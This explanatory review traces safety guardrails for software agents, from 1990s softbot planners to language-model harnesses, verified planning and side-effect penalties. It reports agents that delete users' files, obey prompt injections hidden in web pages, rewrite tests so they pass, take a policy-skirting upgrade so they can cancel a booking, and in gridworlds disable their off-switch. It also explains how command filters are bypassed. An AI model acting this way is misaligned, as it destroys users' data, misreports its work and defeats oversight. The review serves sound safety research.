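# Guardrails for autonomous software agents: from early safety research to language-model agents

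## What counts as a software agent and what counts as a guardrail

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Early agents searched the internet and tidied files, and many current ones write and run code. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to keep an agent's actions within limits that people set. It may be part of the agent, such as a rule in the procedure that picks the next action, or outside it, such as a lock on files the agent could otherwise reach. Researchers have worked on such mechanisms since the early 1990s, first for agents that planned with formal logic and now for agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as Claude and GPT.

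### Agents and ordinary programs

Researchers in the 1990s disagreed about what distinguishes an agent from any other program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about ten rival definitions and tested several of them on a payroll program. The loosest, from a standard textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If reading input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires an agent to sense an environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. By this definition the payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits for the next call. A thermostat is still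 an agent, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a risk of having any definition.

The feedback matters more for safety than the label does, because if each action depends on the result of the one before, nobody can check all the agent's actions before it starts. At any moment, an observer has only the trace, which is the sequence of actions the agent has taken so far, and whatever they can infer about the next action.

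*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes Rodney, an early agent of this kind for the Unix operating system, which they called a softbot, short for software robot. Rodney had commands that change things, such as moving or compressing a file, in place of a robot's arms, and commands that report things, such as listing a folder, in place of its cameras. The user stated a goal and Rodney worked out which commands to issue, whereas the author of a shell script fixes their order in advance.

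### A planner frees disk space

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) shows how an agent can follow an instruction and still do harm. In its example, the owner of a nearly full disk asks an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

A classical planner handles the request with a symbolic state, an action model and a search procedure. The symbolic state is a list of logical facts, such as that `paper.tex` is a file. The action model explicitly describes when an action is possible and what it changes. Its entry for the Unix deletion command `rm` records that the named file no longer exists afterwards. The search procedure looks for a sequence of actions whose combined effects make the goal true.

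On each pass through its loop, Rodney chooses whether to execute a step of the current plan or plan further. To plan further, it picks an open goal, such as disk use below 90%, and lists the ways to close it. Either the current state already satisfies the goal, or some action would, such as `rm paper.tex`. Rodney adds that action to the plan, and the action's preconditions become open goals. It then checks for conflicts, which are steps whose effects would undo a goal the plan has already secured. If it can't repair a conflict, it returns to its most recent choice and tries another option, such as compressing old files. To execute a step, Rodney sends the command to Unix, updates its list of facts with the effects and removes the step from the plan. If the command fails, it also returns to its most recent choice.

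Textbook planners of the time assumed that information about the starting state was complete and correct, that only the agent changed anything, and that its actions were perfectly predictable. Unix breaks the first two assumptions, since no agent has a list of every file and other users keep changing things. Etzioni and his co-authors therefore let a fact be true, false or unknown, and they separated effects that change the world from effects that only reveal something about it, such as the three numbers the word-count command reports. By 1994 they had described more than forty Unix commands this way.

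Planning algorithms of this family were proven sound, meaning that any plan they output reaches the goal if the assumptions hold. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, pointed out that soundness does not guarantee safety, because many plans may reach the same goal with different side effects. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the user did not ask for. Still, the design makes an agent much easier to constrain, because the plan lists consequences such as "`paper.tex` no longer exists" before the agent acts, in a form that a program can compare with a rule.

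### A language model frees disk space

A language-model agent is a software agent in which a large language model chooses the next action. The model only turns text into text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function, such as sending an email or running a shell command. The formula "Agent = model + harness" became popular in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from a draught horse's tack, through programmers' scripts for testing software, to its present use.

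*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a fairly typical harness. At the start, the harness assembles a system prompt, the standing text that sets out the agent's role, how to use each tool and the rules of behaviour. On each turn, it sends the conversation so far to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the conversation; if not, it delivers the output as the final answer. It then compacts the accumulated text if it has passed a size limit, and starts the next turn.

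In the full-disk example, the first tool call might request the size of every folder. The returned list includes a large folder named `old_drafts`. On the second turn, the model might produce the command `rm -r old_drafts`, and the harness runs it.

The pattern goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They write the agent's context at step *t* as everything it has observed and done up to then,

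c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action; the next action depends on c_t. Their addition was to enlarge the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is a "thought". It changes nothing outside the agent and only lengthens the context for later steps. In the disk example the model may write that the drafts look old and nobody needs them, and then issue the deletion. The thought makes the decision easier for a person to follow. Nothing in the loop tests it against the disk.

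The context and the trace also differ in long sessions. The trace is the full record of what the agent did, while the context is what remains for the model to read after compaction. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 28 of these reports, the user's instructions were no longer in the context.

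The second design lacks an action model. No part of the loop holds a written description of what `rm` does. The model learned a good deal about the command from its training text, but that knowledge is stored in numerical weights, where no rule can refer to it, and the harness has only a string of characters. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde. Unix reads an unescaped tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare older agents, which invoked operations through formal interfaces, with language-model agents, which infer the right call from a tool's description in plain language. They judge the newer approach more flexible but less predictable and verifiable. That seems right, and the added flexibility is substantial, since a language model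 can try almost any command, while someone had to write a logical description of each new command before Rodney could use it.

### Where a guardrail can sit

Between the owner's request and the emptied disk there are six places where a guardrail could save `paper.tex`.

The earliest point at which a guardrail can act is the choice of action. Weld and Etzioni proposed constraints that rule out a harmful step while the planner is still assembling the plan. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is an instruction in the prompt, such as "delete nothing that has no backup." Zhong and colleagues count 56 reports of models failing to follow such instructions, some because the instruction had dropped out of the context and more because the model ignored it. The reports come from public complaints and security findings, so they show how guardrails fail but are weak evidence of how often.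 Macedo calls a system an agent harness only if at least one of its controls works whether or not the model obeys, so a prompt alone does not qualify. It is still a guardrail, though a weak one, because the term depends on what people intend a mechanism to do, whether or not it succeeds.

A guardrail can also act between an agent's choice of an action and its execution. An execution monitor inspects each action at that point and can stop it. Harnesses do this with policies on their built-in tools and with filters that match shell commands against patterns. The six major products that Zhong and colleagues compared ship with between zero and about 150 default filter rules. Without an action model, a filter that blocks `rm` does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python with the same effect. In 52 of the reports, a filter matched on the command's text and missed what the command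 would do.

The environment's permissions apply however a command is written. If the operating system denies the agent write access to a folder, every method of deleting files there fails. Many harnesses offer a sandbox, which lets commands reach only certain files. But an agent needs access to the files it works on, so `paper.tex` is as exposed inside the sandbox as it was before. Sandboxing also blocks legitimate work, and users who run into this often enough turn it off.

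Human approval is the guardrail most users have met, since most harnesses prompt the user before acting. Interrupting users is an old problem. Etzioni and Weld wanted their softbot to weigh the effort of finding something out itself against the nuisance of asking its user. A coding session can run to hundreds of tool calls, and according to Zhong and colleagues, people who face constant prompts often approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off. The prompt may also show too little. A request to build a project looks harmless whatever the build script reads or overwrites.

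Developers can use human feedback to train a language model to propose some actions less often, so that it might suggest archiving files instead of deleting them. This training has no real counterpart in the classical planner, whose builders wrote its rules down. The trained limit applies in every harness that uses the model, but nobody can tell from the weights whether it covers a particular folder on a particular disk.

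The last place is the power to stop the agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes deciding when execution may stop among a harness's jobs, and a person can usually kill the process too. Franklin and Graesser noted in 1996 that a human can't always pull the plug, and that agents which travel across the internet may be beyond recall. The agent also has to be stopped in time. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the victims recovered their data, 40% were unrecoverable.

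### From Asimov's laws to week-long tasks

The founding text of the subject is Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), which published three laws for robots that he and the editor John W. Campbell had formulated in 1940. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment in design and collected the difficulties they raise, many of them about the meaning of words. In one story, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear. A year after Clarke's paper, Weld and Etzioni borrowed the First Law for their title and opened by asking how to define "harm" formally.

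By then softbots existed. Etzioni and his co-authors had begun circulating their report on the Unix softbot in November 1992, and a version for the wider internet was running by the summer of 1994. That July, Etzioni and Weld described the internet version's safety features as preliminary and not yet implemented.

Mobile agents, programs that move from one machine to another and keep running, raised a different worry, because the owner of the receiving machine has to run a stranger's code. General Magic had a language for such agents, Telescript, but Etzioni and Weld (1995) noted in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* that few sites could yet receive them. Work on mobile agents continued through the late 1990s. In 2000, the Electric Elves project put software assistants into daily office use. By 2003, researchers were writing policies for what agents may and must do, kept separate from the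 agents' code. In 2016 and 2017, safety became a topic in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward and may learn the wrong thing if the reward leaves out something people care about.

Language-model agents date from 2022. Yao and colleagues tested one on a text game about household tasks, with one or two worked examples in its prompt. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods trained on thousands of examples or more. Developers could now build an agent for a new task by writing a page of text.

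Progress since then has been very fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement. Coding agents have millions of users, and nobody will read every command in a week's worth of work.

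Separate research communities developed the older guardrails in response to different threats. Planning researchers worried about mistakes by an agent that was trying to carry out an order. Security researchers worried about malicious code and preferred to assume nothing about a program's intent. Reinforcement learning researchers worried about misspecified goals, which an agent may pursue very competently. A language-model agent can fail in all three ways. Zhong and colleagues report agents that deleted files when the user had asked for them to be renamed, agents that followed an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page, and agents that rewrote tests when told to make them pass.

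## Planners that refuse harmful steps

A planner whose only goal is to get disk use below 90% treats deleting `paper.tex` and compressing old logs as equally good plans. Weld and Etzioni wanted the agent to tell these plans apart without slowing the planner down much. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they rejected three methods that were more obvious than the one they chose.

Weld and Etzioni's agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint, and they limited what a constraint can express so that a planner can check it quickly. They settled for this weaker approach because the alternatives were less practical. An agent that scored every possible state of the world to find the plan with the best result would, in the worst case, have to examine every plan instead of stopping at the first one that worked. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless before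 taking it would also be too slow. Engineers could build safe reactions in by hand, but they would have to redo the work for each kind of goal and for each user with a different idea of harm.

### Conditions the agent must not disturb

The stricter of their two kinds of constraint is `dont-disturb`, which names a condition that the agent must never make false. For the full disk, the constraint is

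dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The symbol ∨ means "or" and *f* can be anything, so the agent may not remove a file from the disk unless a copy exists on tape.

Formally, let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the *j*-th action of the plan. Let C be the condition, and let θ be a substitution that puts particular names in place of its variables, so that Cθ might be the claim that `paper.tex` is on tape or is a file. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* and every θ,

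if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means that the description on the left logically implies the claim on the right. If the steps could run in more than one order, every order has to pass.

Because of the "if" clause, the constraint forbids only new violations. Suppose the condition is that nobody else can read any file belonging to a user called Gore. The agent may not make any of those files readable, but if Gore's `.plan` file is already readable, the agent has no duty to protect it.

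A set of `dont-disturb` constraints is always consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Even protecting both a fact and its opposite makes sense, since the agent must then leave that fact unchanged. If users could instead require that conditions hold outright, two requirements might be incompatible, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such requirements is consistent. Consistency is still a modest guarantee, because with enough `dont-disturb` constraints, doing nothing may be the only way to satisfy them all.

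### The violation test and the four repairs

Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. For every effect E of the action and every constraint C, the function violation(E, C) returns the condition under which E would break C. For example, if E makes P false and C protects P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q ("Q is false"), because the constraint still holds as long as Q is true. A result of "false" means that E never breaks C, and "true" means that it always does.

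Unless the result is "false", the planner has four possible repairs:

- It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start. Making `.plan` readable does no new harm if it was readable before.
- It can *confront* the threat if the effect happens only under some condition S, by taking on the extra goal that S is false when the action runs. Moving a file in Unix can destroy another file that already has the new name, for instance, so the planner could first move that other file out of the way.
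- It can *evade* the threat by making sure that the condition returned by the test is false once the action has run. It works backwards through the action to find what must hold beforehand, and adds that as a goal.
- Otherwise it must *refuse* to add the action, and go back to look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the planner is considering `rm paper.tex`. One effect of the command is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), so the deletion violates the constraint if the file has no copy on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because `paper.tex` exists at the start, and it can't confront it, because `rm` deletes unconditionally. It can still evade the violation or refuse the deletion. To evade, it adds the goal written.to.tape(paper.tex) and finds an action that achieves it, so the finished plan copies the file to tape before deleting it.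 If the machine has no tape drive, the planner refuses the deletion and looks for another way to free space. If it can't free enough, the agent turns down the user's order.

Each call to the test takes time at most proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of basic claims in the constraint when it is written as "or" clauses joined by "and". For the tape constraint, *c* is 2. Among the repairs, refusal takes constant time and disavowal takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. Weld and Etzioni could say much less about how many plans the planner would go through. Refusals leave it fewer options, which may speed up the search, but they may also force it to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

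### Tidiness comes last

Some conditions need to hold only when the agent has finished. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files, and the user won't mind as long as it compresses them again. Weld and Etzioni wrote this as restore(compressed(f)). A plan of *n* steps for a goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Only the final state Wₙ counts, and the last clause makes an exception for anything the user's own goal requires.

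`dont-disturb` constraints always override the user's order, which always overrides `restore` constraints. An agent should refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files, but it should carry out an order even if that means leaving a file uncompressed.

The planner handles tidiness in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, without checking for mess. It then runs the violation test on each action against the `restore` constraints, adds a cleanup goal for each condition the plan spoils, and extends the plan to achieve as many of these goals as it can, abandoning any that it runs out of ways to achieve. This method can miss a tidy plan, because if the first phase picks an action that makes a permanent mess, the second phase won't replace it with a cleaner one. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they tried, and they thought this was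 because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible.

### The same test with a shell and a language model

The guarantee depends on an explicit action model and on the textbook planner's assumptions that information is complete, the world is static and the effects of actions are predictable. A language-model agent with a shell can't rely on any of these, though some of the gaps are easier to close than others.

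A planner that refuses harmful steps needs to know whether its information is complete. If a test returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape", that may be true, or a language-model agent may never have looked. The softbot project had a partial answer to this problem. Etzioni and Weld gave the example of a request to send memos to someone called Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The softbot could not assume that the one Mitchell it knew of was the only one, so it ran a command that listed them all and then recorded that its knowledge of Mitchells there was complete. A harness could similarly treat every file as unprotected until the agent had read a catalogue of backups. The agent would run more commands and refuse more often, but it would not have to guess whether a file was backed up.

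The planner's protections can fail when anyone other than the agent changes files during a task. If the user edits `paper.tex` after the agent has archived it, the fact written.to.tape(paper.tex) is still on the agent's list, and the deletion destroys the newer version. The definition protects only what was true in W₀, so a document that the user writes an hour after the agent starts has no protection at all. The planner would disavow the threat because the file did not exist at the start. These problems could not arise in the 1994 work, which assumed that only the agent changed anything. For a week-long task, someone would need to keep the starting state up to date.

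Of these problems, uncertain effects are the most familiar to programmers. For example, a backup may stop halfway because the tape is full. A language model can often read the error message and change its plan, but only if it sees the message in time. If an agent puts the backup and the deletion on one line, separated by a semicolon, the shell deletes the file even if the backup failed.

The action model is the hardest thing to replace. Weld and Etzioni's logic had no general rules for deriving indirect consequences, so each action's description had to list every fact that the action could change. That is feasible for `rm` but not for `python cleanup.py`, whose effects depend on the program in the file, and no general procedure can work out in advance what an arbitrary program will do. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge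 of AI Systems* that any model of a complex setting is bound to be incomplete, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it. An effect missing from the model can't trigger the violation test, however well the rest of the planner works.

### Whether these constraints capture harm

Weld and Etzioni ended their paper with a list of open questions, including whether constraints like `dont-disturb` and `restore` are the right way to represent harm.

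Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction, but neither of Weld and Etzioni's constraints does. They considered adding a person's name to each constraint, so that the agent would also stop that person, or everyone, from violating it. But the agent would not know what other people were trying to do, and might tidy up around someone who was still working. It might also turn down useful work to keep watch for dangers it could prevent. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

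Another gap is deciding how much of a resource an agent may use, since many orders legitimately use something up. An agent told to use as little as possible may have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which requires the heavy computation the design was meant to avoid. Weld and Etzioni also left open how an agent could trade one harm against another without that computation, and how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

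Nine years later, *A Reliable Natural Language Interface To Household Appliances* (Yates, Etzioni and Weld, 2003) described a case where neither constraint worked. Its system turned typed English requests into plans for a simulated Panasonic telephone with an answering machine. The phone had a single command that deleted all messages, so a planner asked to delete the old ones might delete the new ones too. A `dont-disturb` constraint on messages was too strict, since users sometimes want to delete them, and `restore` was useless because deletion is irreversible. Yates and colleagues instead made the phone's entire current state part of the goal, except for whatever the user had asked to change. This rule treats every change the user did not request as a harm, so nobody has to list harms in advance.

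The rule worked because five database tables held everything there was to know about the phone. Nobody can write such a goal for a computer with a shell. Even on the phone, the rule needed an exception. The planner deleted selected messages by playing through them one by one, which marks new messages as old, and the goal in the worked example allows this change. The system interpreted 82% of 61 test requests without help, and all of those interpretations were correct. However, these figures measure how well it understood English and provide little evidence about side effects.

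Agents that learn pose a different problem, because their plans can change after someone has checked them. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000 as an answer to Weld and Etzioni, Gordon (2011) represented plans as finite-state machines, which are diagrams of states with rules for moving between them. A model checker, which searches every state a plan can reach, tested the plan against properties such as "Never delete a user's file" before the agent went into use and again whenever learning changed the plan. Because checking from scratch could take too long, Gordon proved that some kinds of change can never break certain classes of property, and wrote faster algorithms for rechecking after other changes. One of these algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

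Planning researchers have continued to study both how to avoid harm and how to define it. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz et al. (2022) developed ways for planners to recognise states from which a forbidden condition is inevitable, so that they can backtrack before reaching that condition. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) proposed a different account of harm, in which a side effect is bad because of its effect on the agency of others in the same environment.

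### Soteria checks a language model's plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) brought verified planning to language-model agents. Earlier systems had done this in part. LLM+P (2023), for example, passes the planning to a classical planner, which gives sound plans but can describe the world only in simple logical facts. In *SOTERIA*, the language model writes the plan and a separate program checks it.

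The system first needs something to check against. For each domain, such as an airline's customer service, a language model reads the written policy and the tool descriptions and drafts two kinds of formal statement. A tool contract gives the conditions that must hold before a call and those that will hold after it, so it is a small action model. A policy specification is a formula about the trace. People then correct the drafts and go through the policy clause by clause to see that the formulas cover it. This took He and colleagues a few hours per domain. One of their formulas is

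∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true.

In words, every call *c* that cancels a reservation must follow a call *c′*, with the same reservation number, that confirmed the customer had not flown any part of the trip.

The model responds to a request by writing a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph in which each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards decide which step comes next. The model can also reuse ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures. For a cancellation request, it might write a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates how many hours ago the customer booked, cancels if it was 24 hours or less, and otherwise declines.

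Soteria then translates the plan into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. At each step *s*, the translation keeps a formula Σ(s) that summarises what could be true of the plan's data at that point. The verifier checks three things before the agent calls any tool. First, every call must meet its contract, meaning that Σ(s) and the guard together imply the call's precondition. Second, the plan must never get stuck, so the guards at each step have to cover every case, as "24 or less" and "more than 24" do. Third, every path through the plan must satisfy the policy, which the verifier checks using a log of the calls each path would make. The cancellation plan fails the third check because one path's log contains a cancellation but no flown-flight check. The model receives a description of the failure and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.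 If it never succeeds, Soteria goes ahead with the version that passed the most checks.

During execution, a language model again chooses each tool call. It sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. Because the model may depart from the plan, an execution monitor adds each proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the longer trace would break a rule. The monitor also checks each result against the tool's contract and aborts the run if the result violates it, although by then the tool has already acted.

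If the monitor blocks a cancellation, the model receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. The reason might be that it must first check whether any of the flights have been flown. The model can then make the check and cancel if the result allows. Without the plan, a blocked agent would have to work out the next steps itself. Making the check in order to cancel is close to Weld and Etzioni's evasion, in which the planner archives a file so that it may delete it.

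### What the zero violations mean

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and a terminal. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative for each model and benchmark. The alternatives included a second language model as judge and two rule-based monitors. Soteria broke no rules with any model, while each alternative broke rules on at least 7% of its tasks. The results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, were as follows.

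| Benchmark | Policy in the prompt only: finished | Policy in the prompt only: finished without a violation | Soteria: finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the two customer-service benchmarks, Soteria's gain is large even when rule violations are ignored. Without Soteria, the model often failed by looking everything up and then handing the customer to a human, and a plan that named the next action fixed this. On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent finished more tasks, and Soteria scores higher only because most of those runs broke a rule. With the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, the advantage is uncertain. Over five runs of the airline tasks with fewer retries allowed, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.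 Soteria is also expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan at every turn. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 with the prompt alone.

Soteria's monitor, rather than its verified plan, eliminated violations on the airline tasks. When He and colleagues added the system's components one at a time, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unchecked plan, 10 with a verified plan, 12 with sub-plans added, and none once the monitor was added. The corresponding counts for Gemini 3 Flash were 27, 24, 22 and zero. Verifying a plan gives little assurance about an agent that can depart from it. Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only the steps in a fully verified plan, but it would also block a harmless, unplanned request to look up a second reservation.

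Zero is also the expected result, since the monitor enforced the same rules that defined a violation. He and colleagues corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The figure therefore shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules are right, and their own examples suggest how rules can fall short. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a customer to business class to make the booking eligible for cancellation, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround that the policy does not permit. None of their 24 airline formulas rules it out. The relevant formula is satisfied if an earlier lookup showed business class, and a lookup after the upgrade would show that.

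The Toolathlon rules also handle the disk example poorly. A formula can cover cancellations by referring to calls to an airline's cancellation tool, but a terminal tool runs any command, so the rules for it match text instead. They block commands that contain `rm -rf` or a few close variants, and commands that contain both the letters "rm" and one of four file extensions, `.xlsx`, `.docx`, `.pdf` and `.csv`. They allow `rm paper.tex` and `rm -r old_drafts` without a backup, but block `python transform.py sales.csv` because the word "transform" contains "rm".

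## Damage the user did not ask for

A rule that blocks `rm -rf` works only because somebody anticipated that command. Reinforcement learning researchers looked for a guardrail that would not need a list of harms. They wanted to measure how much disruption of any kind an agent causes in its surroundings and subtract that amount from its reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traced such damage to what a reward leaves out. A reward that covers one aspect of the environment implies indifference to the others, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. An agent rewarded only for freeing disk space, for example, will delete a thesis before a cache if the thesis is larger.

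### A price on lost options

A ban on irreversible actions would be too blunt. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo what it did, but only the vase was avoidable. They therefore put a price on disruption. At each step *t*, the agent receives

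r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here *r* is the task reward for action a_t in state s_t. The function *d* measures how far the new state is from a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and the weight β scales the penalty for that distance. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps by walking into the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

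Distance could simply mean the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so the agent pays as much for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues count lost options instead. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, which is 1 if the agent is already there, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over the set S of all states:

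d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_{y∈S} max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals where relative reachability counts states, and call their method attainable utility preservation. For a goal *g*, let V_g(s) be the most reward the agent could still earn from state *s* if it pursued *g* alone. The penalty is the average change over a set G of such goals:

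d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|G|) · Σ_{g∈G} |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|.

Krakovna and colleagues give this form. Turner and colleagues add up the changes and divide by a scaling term, such as the total value still attainable if the agent does nothing, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units of reward. They assume the designers probably got the task reward wrong and will want to correct it later. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected goal will be, but an action that makes many arbitrary goals harder to achieve is likely to make that one harder too.

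Suppose deleting `paper.tex` earns 4 for the space it frees, and compressing it into an archive earns 3. The agent has two other goals to preserve. Editing the paper is worth 10 while the file is at hand, and playing a song from another folder is worth 8. With β set to 1, the totals are as follows.

| Action | Task reward | Value of editing | Value of the song | Average change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
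| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Archive | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The agent archives the file although no rule mentions papers, backups or deletion, but this result depends on the penalty's weight. The agent would delete the paper at weights below about 0.22 and do nothing at weights above 6. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 in each test environment and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure for a real computer would have little need for the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, lowering the weight until the agent starts doing useful work.

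The absolute value bars in d_AU penalise gains as much as losses. If freeing disk space makes it possible to install a large program, the agent is penalised for that too. Turner and colleagues accept this because an agent that stays on can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone gives an agent that expects to be switched off no reason to leave the switch working. In their tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern, but warned that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people want.

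Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small puzzles on a board of squares. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, so the goals did not specify what counted as damage. An ordinary learner caused the side effect in three of the five puzzles: it permanently pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled the off-switch. With the penalty, a perfect model of the puzzle and the ability to look nine steps ahead, an agent avoided the side effect in all five. An agent with the penalty but no model failed the off-switch puzzle. As few as five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which supports the idea that unrelated goals depend on many of the same things.

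### Choosing the baseline

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline, the state s′ with which the agent compares the results of its actions. Weld and Etzioni's planner used the starting state, W₀, which was adequate in a world where nothing changed unless the agent changed it. Krakovna and colleagues show how this baseline can fail when other things change, using the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish is moving towards a hungry customer, and once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent with this baseline therefore takes the dish off the belt. On a shared computer, it would have a similar reason to stop users from deleting their own files.

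A second possible baseline is the state that would exist by now if the agent had never acted. The customer then gets the sushi, since that would have happened anyway. But in another puzzle, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. It therefore collects the reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Similarly, an agent that had rescued files from an automatic purge could gain by returning them to the purge folder.

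Both groups settled on comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing a rescue. This baseline misses delayed damage. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the break. The remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing more, simulate what happens if it does nothing at this step or afterward, and compare the two. An agent with shell access can easily cause delayed damage, for instance by scheduling a job that empties a folder at midnight.

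Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction at any moment would lead to a crash, a far worse outcome than spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database between servers might lose more data than a careless command would.

### The calculation for an agent with a shell

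Relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, and Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds. A folder of 1,000 files has 2^1000 possible states, counting only whether each file is present or absent and ignoring edits to its contents.

Attainable utility preservation avoids the pairs, but the agent has to learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal. In the gridworlds, which had five possible actions, Turner and colleagues gave it 6,000 practice runs and had it act at random in the first 4,000. An agent that issued random shell commands on a real machine would cause the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent. The method also has to predict the baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing, so it needs a model of every other program and user on the machine as well as the description of each command that the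 1994 planner needed.

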